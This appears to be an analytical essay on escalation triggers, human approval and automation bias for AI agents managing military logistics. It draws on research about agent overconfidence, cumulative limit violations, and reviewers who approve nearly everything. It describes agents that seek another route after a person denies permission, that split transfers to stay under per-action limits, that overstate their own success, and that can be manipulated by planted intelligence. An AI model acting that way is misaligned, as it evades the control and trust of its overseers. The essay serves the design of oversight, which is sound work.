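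Burak Oktenli, in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, wants a system to hand over to a person whenever trust in its inputs drops or its proposed action doesn't match its own assessment. The second condition can be checked with a simple comparison of the agent's outputs, for example if it forecasts that 3rd Battalion will run out of fuel on Thursday and then proposes to take fuel from that battalion.

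Richard and colleagues base their approach to the tested range on driverless cars, whose developers declare the weather, road types and speeds that a car can handle. A headquarters could declare the number of units, the oldest acceptable stock report and the kinds of mission that its agent can handle. Richard and colleagues warn that this is harder in war, where an adversary contests the conditions. Even a crude list is useful, however, because an agent can leave its tested range unnoticed. The paper's hypothetical readiness agent starts making recommendations about new units as soon as they come under command, and nothing in its output would show that it had not been tested for them.

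A trigger also has to fire early. Annett and Giordano ask for anomaly signals that are noticeable and early enough for a person to respond before the consequences arrive. For a convoy, the signal has to come before the trucks leave, not when they reach the bridge.

### The list that commanders already keep

Commanders have long given their staffs a list of things to report to them at once. American doctrine calls these items commander's critical information requirements. An NDU Press article (2024) describes them as information that the commander lacks but needs in order to decide. Joint Staff J7's *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), a guide from the US military's joint training office, divides them into those about the enemy and the environment and those about friendly forces.

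A well-made item on this list closely resembles a trigger. The guide shows a display that attaches conditions to each possible decision, in the form "if this and this, then consider that action". A brigade's version might be "if the main supply route closes and the artillery has less than a day's fuel, then consider delaying the attack". The guide advises staffs to write these items during planning, not on the operations floor, and to revise them as the mission changes. It also separates them from "wake-up criteria", which are events such as a soldier's death that the commander must hear about even if they require no decision.

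The list tells people what to report, while a trigger stops the agent from acting. An officer who reports that the route has closed can keep rerouting trucks if that is within his authority, but an agent that hits a trigger must leave the decision alone until somebody answers. The list also covers only the outside world and the state of friendly forces. An agent also needs a trigger for when it is operating outside the conditions in which it was tested, an item no commander needed for a logistics officer.

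Copying the list into the software would also copy its faults. The U.S. Army's *Critical Information for Informed Decision Making* describes a division that assessed its operation every day but didn't deliberately re-examine its planning assumptions. An agent would apply the resulting outdated requirements exactly as written. It is sensible to have every trigger expire with the order it supports.

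Headquarters can also set triggers that send decisions to someone too senior. Joint Staff J7 warns that when a senior commander keeps information requirements for decisions he has already delegated, subordinates have more to report and act more slowly. If the supply officer may approve a transfer of 3,000 litres, the agent should escalate a transfer of that size to that officer.

### When asking is worth the cost

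Asking takes a reviewer's time and delays the action, so a brigade can't have its agent ask about everything. A simple calculation shows when asking is worth the time and delay.

Let p be the chance that the agent's proposed action is wrong, and L the loss if it is. An agent that acts alone has an expected loss of p × L. If it asks, the reviewer catches some share r of the errors, which reduces the expected loss to (1 − r) × p × L. The brigade also pays c for the reviewer's time and D for the delay. Asking is better when

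p × L > (1 − r) × p × L + c + D

which simplifies to

**r × p × L > c + D**

L, c and D must be in the same unit. Suppose r = 0.8, L = 100, c = 1 and D = 2, so the right side is 3. At p = 0.05, the left side is 4 and the agent should escalate. At p = 0.03, the left side is 2.4 and the agent should go ahead. The two sides are equal at p = 0.0375.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simpler version, in which an agent escalates when its chance of error exceeds the ratio of labour cost to error cost. This is the same rule, assuming that the reviewer is always right and delay does no harm. With L = 100 and c = 1, the agent would escalate whenever the chance of error was above 1%. If reviewers make mistakes or delay does harm, the agent has reason to escalate less.

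If the reviewer is tired and catches only half the errors, the left side in the 5% case falls to 2.5, and under the rule the agent should act alone. That is right for small matters, since there is little point in consulting someone who approves nearly everything. For serious matters, the brigade should find a better reviewer instead of letting the agent act alone.

More time may also improve the reviewer's judgment. Annett and Giordano accept that human review causes delay but argue that it can allow more accurate discernment. In the rule's terms, waiting raises both r and D. If waiting ten more minutes would raise r from 0.5 to 0.8 in the 5% case, it would reduce expected loss by 1.5 units, so it's worthwhile if the extra delay causes less loss than that. Annett and Giordano offer no measurements, so a brigade would have to use exercises to measure how much the extra time helps its reviewers.

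*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who serves several agents, each of which can search for missing information, continue with other work or ask the person. In the model, the best choice for one agent depends on whether the person is free and what the other agents need. Asking early can reduce the delay, because the agent can continue with other parts of the task while it waits. The brigade's agent should therefore ask about the artillery's fuel as soon as it forecasts the shortage, and plan the convoy in the meantime. But the model also shows that the more independent work an agent has, the sooner it may be best to ask, which increases the demand on the person.

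The rule leaves out the harm a reviewer does by rejecting a good plan. It also needs a number for L, so the commander has to decide how bad it is for the guns to be unable to move. The hardest number to get is p, because it usually comes from the agent.

### Do agents know when they are likely to be wrong?

An agent is well calibrated when its confidence matches its results, so that it is right nine times out of ten when it claims to be 90% sure. Suppose the brigade's agent reports a 2% chance of error when the true chance is 10%. With the earlier costs, it calculates an expected error cost of 1.6, which is below the escalation cost of 3, so it goes ahead. The true expected cost is 8, so it should have escalated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction raises expected costs. An underconfident agent wastes the reviewer's time by escalating decisions it should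 have made itself.

Their experiments show how much this varies between models. They gave eight language models decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers supplied a figure for the accuracy of such predictions and looked for the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B, so Llama tended to escalate even when its prediction was almost certainly right. Size and model family did not predict the result. A headquarters that replaces one model with another may therefore change how often its agent escalates, even if the triggers stay the same.

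When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, models were overconfident in 66% of model-condition pairs. Averages hid some of the errors. GPT-5-mini estimated its own accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low in one condition and 27 points too high in another.

Longer tasks produce worse results. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had AI agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked the same models to judge whether the attempts had succeeded. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted success 73% of the time on average and succeeded 35% of the time. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models may well solve more of these tasks, but that wouldn't by itself make them better at recognising their failures.

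An agent's doubts halfway through a task are a poor basis for an escalation trigger. Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence often fell as the work went on, but by about the same amount in successful attempts as in failed ones. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five models on long research questions. In a random pair of one successful and one failed attempt, the agent's final confidence was higher for the successful one about 85% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. No signal taken halfway through identified the successful attempt more than 60% of the time. The agents often switched to a different line of search, so their early confidence was about an approach they later dropped.

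Li and colleagues recommend checking an agent's confidence at the end of a task and restarting the task if confidence is low. This would suit an agent that drafts a movement plan and sends nothing until it has finished, but not one that dispatches trucks along the way. Final confidence may also be less useful for plans than for research questions. In the programming study, the models' judgements of finished work were barely better than chance at separating successes from failures. A likely reason is that a researcher can check a name against every clue in the question, whereas a program, like a supply plan, can look correct until somebody tries it.

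To find out whether an agent will stop and ask, a brigade should let it work in a simulated supply system, because describing situations to it won't show this. *DelegationBench* (2026) has 156 invented scenarios about when an agent should act and when it should ask. Every model tested chose to ask less often when doing the task than when judging a proposed action. The scenarios aren't military, and three computer science students labelled the right answers, so those answers are open to argument. But the gap between judging and acting doesn't depend much on the labels.

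### Better estimates, and fixed rules for grave actions

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju improved two models' escalation decisions by telling them that a wrong answer was four times as bad as an escalation and letting them reason at more length. GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, rose from 62.0% to 78.8%, but hardly improved with only one of these changes. Further training on worked examples of how to weigh errors against escalations brought Qwen to nearly 100%, even on a kind of decision that the training had left out.

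That training worked only when the prompt included the accuracy figure, because teaching an agent the cost rule doesn't give it a reliable value of p. Without the figure, the model made up an optimistic one and did the arithmetic correctly, but only 48% to 68% of its decisions were right at a cost ratio of four.

An easier remedy is to ask the judging models to look for faults. When Kaddour and colleagues told them to look for bugs before estimating success, the share of failed attempts that still received a confident prediction of success fell from 72% to 45%. A trigger based on these predictions would still miss nearly half the failures.

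A headquarters can also correct an agent's confidence using its record of past results. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies small models that pass work to larger ones. It uses a model's raw uncertainty only as an input to a separate, learned estimate of success, and finds that the method's cost depends on how well calibrated this estimate is. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, build a similar estimate from signals across the agent's whole trajectory, because errors compound from one step to the next. Either method could work for daily fuel forecasts, since the brigade learns the next day whether each forecast was right.

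Grave decisions are too rare for that. Suppose wrongly sending a convoy down an uncleared route has a loss of 10,000 on the earlier scale, with the other values unchanged. The break-even chance of error is then 3 ÷ 8,000, or about 1 in 2,700. To show with 95% confidence that the agent's error rate is below this, a tester would need about 8,000 independent trials without an error. A brigade never sends that many convoys down uncleared routes, and no simulation reproduces the route well enough to replace real trials.

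A fixed rule should therefore require the agent to ask a person before any such action, however confident it is. For all other actions, the agent can also escalate when its confidence is low, but it should never use high confidence as a reason to skip an escalation that another trigger requires.

### Small steps that add up

Suppose the artillery has 50,000 litres of fuel, and the agent may divert up to 5% of it in a single transfer without asking. The agent makes ten transfers of 2,000 litres. Each is 4% of the original stock, so none needs a person's approval. Together they take 20,000 litres, or 40%, which leaves the artillery without enough fuel to move its guns.

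Basing the limit on the remaining stock hardly helps, because ten diversions of 4% of what is left still take about a third. A cumulative limit of 10% of the original stock would stop the agent before the third transfer, because that transfer would bring the total to 12%. The brigade also has to decide when the total returns to zero. If it resets at midnight, the agent can take 8% just before and another 8% just after. It makes more sense to reset the total when the artillery receives new fuel.

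*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) distinguishes local violations, which are visible in a single proposed action, from cumulative ones, which are visible only in relation to earlier events. A reviewer can spot a local violation, such as a delivery to the wrong unit, from the shipment's destination, but needs to see the earlier shipments to spot a cumulative one. A request to approve the third transfer should therefore include the running total ("this would bring the total to 12%"), because 2,000 litres looks trivial by itself.

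The paper's design keeps an event record that neither the agent nor an attacker can alter. It also traces where things came from, so anything the agent produces carries the history of everything that went into it. For example, the agent might move artillery fuel to the brigade's general supply point, and later send fuel from the supply point to 2nd Battalion. Neither step alone diverts the artillery's fuel to another battalion. If the record keeps the fuel's origin, the second step still counts against the artillery's limit.

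Several agents can also jointly exceed a limit that each of them respects. *The Controllability Trap*, whose irreversibility budget limits a single agent, adds a second budget for the group. In its invented scenario, eight surveillance drones have individual budgets of 5 but share a collective budget of 25. Without a check on the total, they could use 40. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) applies the same idea to large groups of software agents. Its system refuses an action that would exceed the shared budget, even if the access rules allow it. The paper treats a simple sum as inadequate, partly because separate risks can have a common cause. For example, if five fuel transfers cross the same bridge, one air strike can stop them all.

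### Initiative or misunderstanding?

The hardest trigger to write is the one for changes of priority. Suppose that on the night before an attack, the brigade's agent moves 3rd Battalion ahead of 2nd Battalion in the queue for trucks. It may have done so because a new report places an enemy reserve in front of 3rd Battalion, which will need more ammunition. Or it may have taken the order's phrase "be prepared to exploit success" to mean that 3rd Battalion should be supplied first. The new queue is the same in either case, so a person cannot tell from the queue alone which reason the agent had.

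Richard and colleagues describe this problem across a whole campaign. Their agent reorders priorities at several levels of command, and an observer can't tell from the output whether the agent has adapted to new intelligence or misread the commander. Each change creates new taskings at the levels below, where agents and staffs treat the new priority as a legitimate order. Researchers have proposed measures of whether an agent is keeping to its goal, but there's no agreed test.

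Asking the agent to explain itself is of limited help, because it can give a plausible explanation whether or not it has misread the order. Having a second AI model check the explanation doesn't solve the problem. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which altering an agent's reasoning but not its actions increased AI judges' false positives by up to 90%. An enemy can also cause the misreading. *The Controllability Trap* points out that planted intelligence may change how an agent interprets an authentic order.

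Human subordinates reduce such misunderstandings by explaining an order back to their commander before carrying it out. *The Controllability Trap* proposes a more formal version, in which operators write down what a set of instructions means and testers compare the agent's interpretations with the operators' answers. The score is an average, so it can hide a serious error. An agent that interprets nineteen instructions perfectly and one completely wrong scores 0.95.

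Replaying the decision is more informative. The staff can run the agent without the new report, repeating the run several times because an agent can give different answers to the same input. If 3rd Battalion still goes to the front of the queue, the report wasn't the reason. The method would miss cases where the agent needed both the report and a misreading to reach its conclusion, and it takes time that the staff may not have.

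Since staff can't tell the cause from the output, the trigger has to be the change of priority itself. The agent should ask before it moves any unit ahead of the main effort or takes supplies from the main effort, however good its reasons. Commanders can authorise some changes beforehand, in the same "if, and, then" form as their information requirements. For example, if the northern bridge falls and two sources confirm it, 3rd Battalion goes first. The agent can then make those changes at once, but a sound change that nobody foresaw has to wait for an answer, which is a real drawback for a commander who wants subordinates to show initiative. Further down the queue, where a mistake delays a few spare parts, the agent can reorder without asking.

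### Who receives the decision

An escalation has to reach someone who has authority over everything that the decision affects, and that person needs enough information to disagree. In the case of the artillery's fuel, the agent's message might read:

> The agent needs a decision by 2130. This request goes to the brigade operations officer now, and to the deputy commander at 2100 if there is no answer. The agent proposes moving 8,000 of the 9,000 litres of diesel that the artillery has not collected to 2nd Battalion, which will otherwise run short at midnight. The stock report is 40 minutes old. The main doubt is that nobody has confirmed why the artillery left this fuel uncollected. If the guns need it to move, the transfer would strand them. The alternative is to delay 2nd Battalion's move by three hours. If nobody answers by 2130, the agent will cancel the proposal and release the trucks.

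The Brazilian *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* requires each recommendation to come with a justification that the reviewer can trace to its sources, which would cover the stock report. The main doubt is at least as important, since the operations officer needs it to know whom to call. The programming study gives some reason to think that an agent will identify such doubts more often if it is instructed to look for faults.

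The trucks must leave at 2200 to arrive by midnight, and loading takes half an hour, so an answer after 2130 is too late. Giving the operations officer until 2130 would leave no time for anyone else, so the agent has to divide the available time between the people on its list. When several decisions are waiting for the same reviewer, the Brazilian proposal would rank tasks by criteria that the command has set beforehand, such as how critical each one is and how long the opportunity will last.

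Joint Staff J7 advises headquarters to specify who must be told about an event, how soon, and whether an email is enough or a telephone call is required. Many commands put this in a matrix, with kinds of event down the side and people across the top. A brigade can add its agent's escalations to the same matrix. It should also require recipients to acknowledge them, because a message may arrive when nobody is there to read it.

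Military units plan their communications in a similar way, with a primary, an alternate, a contingency and an emergency channel. The Journal of Special Operations Medicine's *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook* (2025) asks medics for such a plan, and lists resupply requests among the things to consider in a medical communications plan. An agent needs a list of people as well as a list of channels, because the operations officer may be asleep, or the radio network she shares with her deputy may be down. The deputy must also have the authority to make the decision.

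### When nobody answers

If no one on the list answers or the links fail, the agent needs a default action. It can hold, which keeps the trucks and fuel reserved while it waits, abort, which cancels the proposal and releases them, or proceed.

Oktenli, in his Modern War Institute article, favours a limited hold followed by an abort, so that an agent can't take an irreversible action without valid authorisation. His main example is a strike near protected civilian infrastructure. *The Controllability Trap* would restrict an agent to reversible actions once it misses a scheduled check with its operator. Both rules assume that doing nothing is the safer choice. This is usually true of a strike, because a commander who hasn't fired can often still fire later, but in logistics the effects of doing nothing can also be irreversible.

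Suppose a field hospital has enough blood for six hours, a convoy carrying more would take three hours to arrive, and the communication links went down an hour ago. The agent can't ask a person whether to send the convoy, so it must compare the expected loss from going, p × L, with the loss from waiting. If p is 0.05 and L is 100 again, the expected loss from going is 5. If the cargo were spare parts and the loss from waiting were 2, the convoy should stay. If the cargo is blood and the loss from waiting is 60, the convoy should go unless the chance of disaster is above 60%. Since the agent's estimate of p is unreliable, the commander should decide in advance whether the default for each kind of cargo is to go or to wait.

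| Decision awaiting an answer | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send spare parts to a unit in reserve | Hold for four hours, then abort | Waiting costs little, but other units need the trucks |
| Divert the artillery's fuel | Abort at 2130 | Later fuel won't help 2nd Battalion, and the guns may need it |
| Send blood by a route cleared in the last 12 hours | Proceed | Patients may die before the links return |
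| Send blood by an uncleared route | Pass the decision to the convoy leader | The danger is grave, and a person is present who can judge it |

Holding vehicles is also dangerous, because loaded trucks in a car park are a target and a convoy that stops halfway may be in more danger than one that continues. The default therefore has to specify what happens to vehicles that have already left.

An instruction to proceed if no one answers is sign-off given in advance, so it needs the same limits on cargo, quantity, route and expiry time as any other permission. An enemy who could jam the brigade's radios and plant a false request for blood could use it to draw a convoy to a place he chose. The hospital's need should therefore appear in at least two independent reports sent before the links failed. Holding the convoy by default is open to a simpler attack, because jamming alone would stop the blood.

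The uncleared route is different because the convoy has people in it. An escalation normally goes upward, but when every senior officer is out of reach, the best available reviewer may be the sergeant in the first truck. She can see the road and knows the commander's intent. The brigade has to give her the authority before the links fail, and the agent has to show her the information it has about the route, including when it was last checked for mines.

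## Human sign-off: what makes an approval a real decision

An agent can escalate every decision to the right person at the right time and still end up making the decisions itself if that person approves whatever arrives. Suppose the brigade operations officer receives the request about the artillery's fuel at 2105 and approves it a minute later. The log entry is the same whether she had already spoken to the artillery and knew the guns could spare the fuel, or had approved thirty requests that evening and read only the first line of this one.

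### Approval, veto and review afterwards

Prior approval is sign-off in the strict sense, with a human in the loop. Under a veto, which is one kind of human-on-the-loop oversight, the agent announces what it will do and goes ahead after a set time unless somebody objects. In a review afterwards, a person can only correct an action that has already taken effect or tighten the limits for next time.

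The effectiveness of a veto depends heavily on how often somebody checks the proposals. Suppose a supply officer checks the agent's screen every 40 minutes, and each proposal takes effect after 15 minutes unless she vetoes it. If proposals arrive at random times, she will see fewer than four in ten of them in time to stop them. The rest will take effect without her review, even though a human is nominally on the loop.

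Review afterwards suits actions that stay reversible, such as a fuel forecast. It also helps officers find patterns: one who reviews a day's transfers together may notice that they all came from the artillery. In the brigade's resupply table, "ask first" requires prior approval and "act" allows only review afterwards. Under "act and report", the named officer can veto the action while the convoy can still turn round, but can only review it after that.

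Choosing one of these forms doesn't settle how much the person has to know or do. Annett and Giordano complain in *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026) that there is no clear standard for how much involvement is enough to inform a human overseer.

### Conditions for a real decision

A reasonable standard is that the reviewer understands the situation, has authority over what the decision affects, has time to think, sees alternatives and can refuse without penalty. Richard and colleagues similarly say that an agent's supervisor needs a working understanding of what the system is doing and where its competence ends, awareness of the wider situation, and the authority and time to intervene before the harm unfolds.

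The person approving an action has to understand what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents involving AI agents and their users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, accepting the risk because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. Some incidents fall into both groups. A short command that looks routine can run a script containing anything. The brigade's equivalent would be a request to "execute transfer order 114", with no mention that the transfer would strand the guns.

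More information doesn't reliably fix this. Richard and colleagues report that transparency tends to improve a supervisor's awareness and performance, but that some displays add mental load and demanding explanations can increase over-reliance. A request should therefore put the consequence and the main doubt at the top and leave the rest for those who want it.

The operations officer also needs authority over the alternatives. If she can refuse the transfer but can't delay 2nd Battalion's move, refusing only leaves that battalion short of fuel. The request also has to mention the delay, or she can't compare it with the transfer.

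A lack of time is hard to make up for. Richard and colleagues report that, in studies of people supervising remote vehicles or several machines at once, the time available to intervene was consistently one of the strongest predictors of how well people took over, and often mattered more than experience. If an approver has only ninety seconds to decide, assigning the decision to a colonel instead of a captain may not help much.

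Refusing a recommendation carries unwritten penalties. If the officer refuses and 2nd Battalion runs dry, everyone knows who refused, but if she approves and the guns are stranded, she can point to the agent's recommendation. The software may also make approving easier by requiring one click to approve and a written explanation to refuse. Richard and colleagues sensibly want officers to record why they reject recommendations. To get those records without favoring approval, a headquarters could also ask for a sentence on a sample of approvals, or collect the reasons at the end of the shift.

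A refusal must also stop the agent from reaching the same result another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents look for another way to act after a person denies permission. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on with a different approach, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was respecting the boundary. The brigade's agent might respond to a refusal by proposing two smaller transfers, or by moving the fuel through the general supply point. The officer should therefore state the result she requires ("the artillery keeps this fuel until 0600") as well as refuse the order in front of her.

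ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report on AI weapons from an American advocacy group, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field, and recommends certification before the military awards a contract. The argument holds for what the screen can show and whether the agent can offer alternatives. But on the day of the operation, a commander can still change the number of reviewers, the time they get and how a refusal is received.

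### How often do people follow wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to miss something because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission).

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET study, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. They use accidents to show that the bias can arise from the user (Tesla's Autopilot), the technical design (Boeing and Airbus aircraft) and the organisation (American air defence). Case studies can show how the bias works but not how common it is.

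The air defence case is the most useful for a headquarters because CSET contrasts the Army's Patriot missile system, which has a "bias towards the system", with the Navy's Aegis, which has a "bias towards the human". In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The system's automated tracking and identification had failed, and crews routinely defaulted to the automated settings. Breaking Defense reports that an Army general, Michael Vane, described the problem of vigilance as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic".

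The opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to rely on it, can be just as deadly. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the case as an example of this tendency, known as algorithm aversion. Training officers simply to distrust their agents would make this error more likely.

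In an earlier experiment, Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft in ten pictures were friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most rounds, participants then saw a suggestion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestions were right or wrong at random. Among people who received AI suggestions, the predicted chance of changing an answer was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course might therefore make reviewers more reliant on an agent. But the measure includes changes towards both right and wrong answers, so it is evidence of how much people rely on advice, and only weak evidence of whether they are wrong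 to do so.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025, and compared them with the 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and education. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, AI background and skill at the task. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, while the description made little difference to the civilians. A brigade should show its reviewers how well the agent has done in tests, since they may well use the information.

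This is encouraging, but results from cadets in a classroom may not hold for officers on a night shift. The surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots became common in between. The cadets were much better at the task, with 77% right in the practice rounds against 52% for the civilians, who were barely better than chance, though the adjustment for skill should deal with most of that difference. The experiment tested only errors of commission. In a staff, omission may be the bigger danger, because a reviewer has nothing to reject if the agent never mentions the battalion reporting by radio.

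Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure is probably misleading, because they count anyone who didn't change an answer as having rejected the advice. Their 516 rounds for the cadets are close to the 524 expected if they included every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). Many of these cadets had presumably already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

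People can also underuse an agent's advice and check it too little at the same time. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own information, yet made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in that setting was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. This policy would suit routine work where the agent's confidence has proved reliable, but it would be a poor rule for grave decisions because agents tend to be overconfident about long tasks.

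### What happens when people supervise agents

Advice about one aircraft at a time is fairly simple to check, but an agent produces a stream of actions. Researchers now have some results on how people handle that.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action individually. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participants. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

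Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. Those with an AI model blocked 53.9%, even though the model had referred all seven excessive actions to them. Those with their own rules blocked only about 40%, and when asked, they had approved nine out of ten of the excessive actions that went through. A system can therefore refer every excessive action for review, and the reviewer may still approve nearly half of them. Participants in all three groups said they felt highly in control, so a reviewer's sense of control is weak evidence of actual control.

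Yan defined the seven actions as excessive, but some participants may have wanted the $12 travel insurance. The same uncertainty would arise in a headquarters, where an officer may approve an unrequested action because it is a good idea. Yan also added participants to the third group after random assignment had ended, which makes comparisons with that group less reliable.

Data from programmers show fatigue more clearly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic had an interest in showing that human review works badly, because it was promoting a feature that replaces most of these requests with an automatic check. Hyrax, a software blog, gives the results of a test behind the announcement, in which human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) and the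 automatic check caught 89%. The humans caught roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A check that blocked every command would catch 100%, so comparing catch rates also requires false-alarm rates. The decline over a session is more informative because it compares human results only with other human results.

Older human-factors research suggests that the problem gets worse when the agent fails. Richard and colleagues summarise this research as showing that more automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but also reduces people's awareness of the situation and makes them worse at recovering when the automation fails. People who only monitor a system notice failures later, take in information more passively, and need time to work out its state before they can act.

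A supply officer in the brigade who has approved the agent's convoys for three weeks may do very well until the agent fails on Thursday morning. She then has to find out where forty trucks are and what each is carrying before she can redirect any of them. Three weeks of smooth operation are no evidence that she can do this. The brigade could have her plan some of the convoys by hand every few days, which is slightly less efficient but helps her keep track of the trucks and their loads.

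### Approvals that become automatic

The readiness-tracking agent that Richard and colleagues describe continuously proposes reassignments, so how much each officer has to review depends on the agent's rate of output rather than the staff's capacity. Officers have the least time for each decision when the fighting is heaviest.

Suppose, for illustration, that a proper check of one reassignment takes four minutes, so she can do 15 in an hour. Suppose also that one proposal in ten is bad, and that she catches 80% of the bad ones she checks. She approves whatever she has no time to check, because holding it would delay the units.

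| Per hour | Before the attack | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 12 | 40 |
| Proposals she can check | 12 | 15 |
| Bad proposals | 1.2 | 4 |
| Bad proposals she refuses | about 1 | 1.2 |
| Bad proposals she approves | about 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Approval rate | 92% | 97% |

Her approval rate rises from 92% to 97% although the agent is no better, and more than ten times as many bad reassignments take effect. The table's figures are also optimistic, because they are calculated as if she stays as alert as she was at the start. At 40 requests an hour, she reaches her fiftieth in 75 minutes, and by their fiftieth request the testers in Anthropic's experiment were catching very little.

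The proposals also depend on one another. A reassignment she approves at 0910 was calculated from the units' positions at 0905, and her last three approvals may have moved some of those units. A request should expire when another approval changes the facts it was based on.

Adding officers helps until they have to coordinate their approvals. Reducing what needs approval works better. The brigade can reserve sign-off for moves by units that support the main effort and let the agent move the others within set limits. It can also limit the agent to 15 requests an hour and have it submit the most serious first. Officers may dislike giving up formal approval of minor moves, but in the example they had already lost it for 25 proposals an hour. With explicit delegation, the agent at least has limits and someone reviews the results.

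*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that are hard to undo. This could work for the brigade if such warnings are rare. If every fifth request has one, officers will learn to click through the extra confirmation too.

### What approval and refusal rates can show

Richard and colleagues observe that approvals become more frequent both when a system becomes more reliable and when approving becomes routine. Suppose that in each of two headquarters an agent makes 1,000 proposals and the officers approve 980. In the first, 20 proposals were bad and the officers refused all of them. In the second, 100 were bad and the officers refused only 20, so the other 80 took effect. The approval rate alone, 98% in both, doesn't distinguish the two cases.

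The approval rate becomes informative once there is an independent estimate of how often the agent is wrong. If 5% of its proposals are bad and officers refuse 3% of all proposals, they caught at most three in five of the bad ones, even if every refusal was correct. A sudden change is also worth investigating, such as a rise in the approval rate in the same hour that requests triple.

A high refusal rate doesn't show that officers are reviewing proposals carefully either. They may be refusing sound proposals because they dislike the agent, or they may have information about the ground that the agent lacks. The recorded reasons help to show why they refused. If an officer writes "The bridge can't take loaded tankers", the staff can feed that correction back to the agent. An entry of "unsure" forty times in a row suggests that the requests are hard to understand.

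To measure how well reviewers catch bad proposals, a headquarters has to know which proposals are bad. It can plant some in an exercise, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. If the officers catch 16 out of 20, their true catch rate is probably between 56% and 94%. That range is wide, but it is far more informative than the approval rate. In Yan's experiment, the people who judged every action approved about 73% of them overall, but they approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the excessive ones. This difference was visible only because of the planted actions.

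During an operation, a second officer can instead re-examine a random sample of approvals, without time pressure and without seeing the first officer's answer. CSET recommends that units using AI decision support record users' mistakes as well as the system's flaws, and that a designated officer keep these records the way the services already report other mishaps. Officers will report mistakes honestly only if they don't expect the records to count against their next promotion.

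### Does approval come too late?

Planted errors and better-rested reviewers can improve the answer to a request, but they don't affect the earlier decisions that shaped the request. Annett and Giordano argue in Breaking Defense that by the time an AI asks a person to approve a strike, it may already have positioned forces and prioritised targets, leaving the person to choose from the remaining options. Requiring approval of every step would solve this but sacrifice the speed that makes the software attractive.

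The argument is mainly about lethal force, but it also fits logistics well. By the time the operations officer reads about the artillery's fuel, the agent has already sent a convoy by the longer road and chosen which stock reports to consult. She can still refuse the transfer, but she has lost the afternoon, when another battalion might have had fuel to lend.

The proposed remedy, Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm), builds human choices into the software before it acts. Commanders would express their intent as constraints, weights on different goals, and rules for how much freedom the agent has in different circumstances. People would exercise authority mainly by designing and adjusting these settings, and much less by approving individual actions.

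The article describes the idea with a frequency spectrum. A(f) is the agent's activity at each frequency f. Low frequencies represent things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and high frequencies represent quick adaptations to local events. A weighting function W(f) sets how strongly each kind of behaviour comes through, much as a stereo equaliser can turn down the treble and leave the bass alone. Applying W(f) to A(f) gives the agent's actual behaviour, S(f). Annett and Giordano want to add fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, so that control can shift gradually between person and machine.

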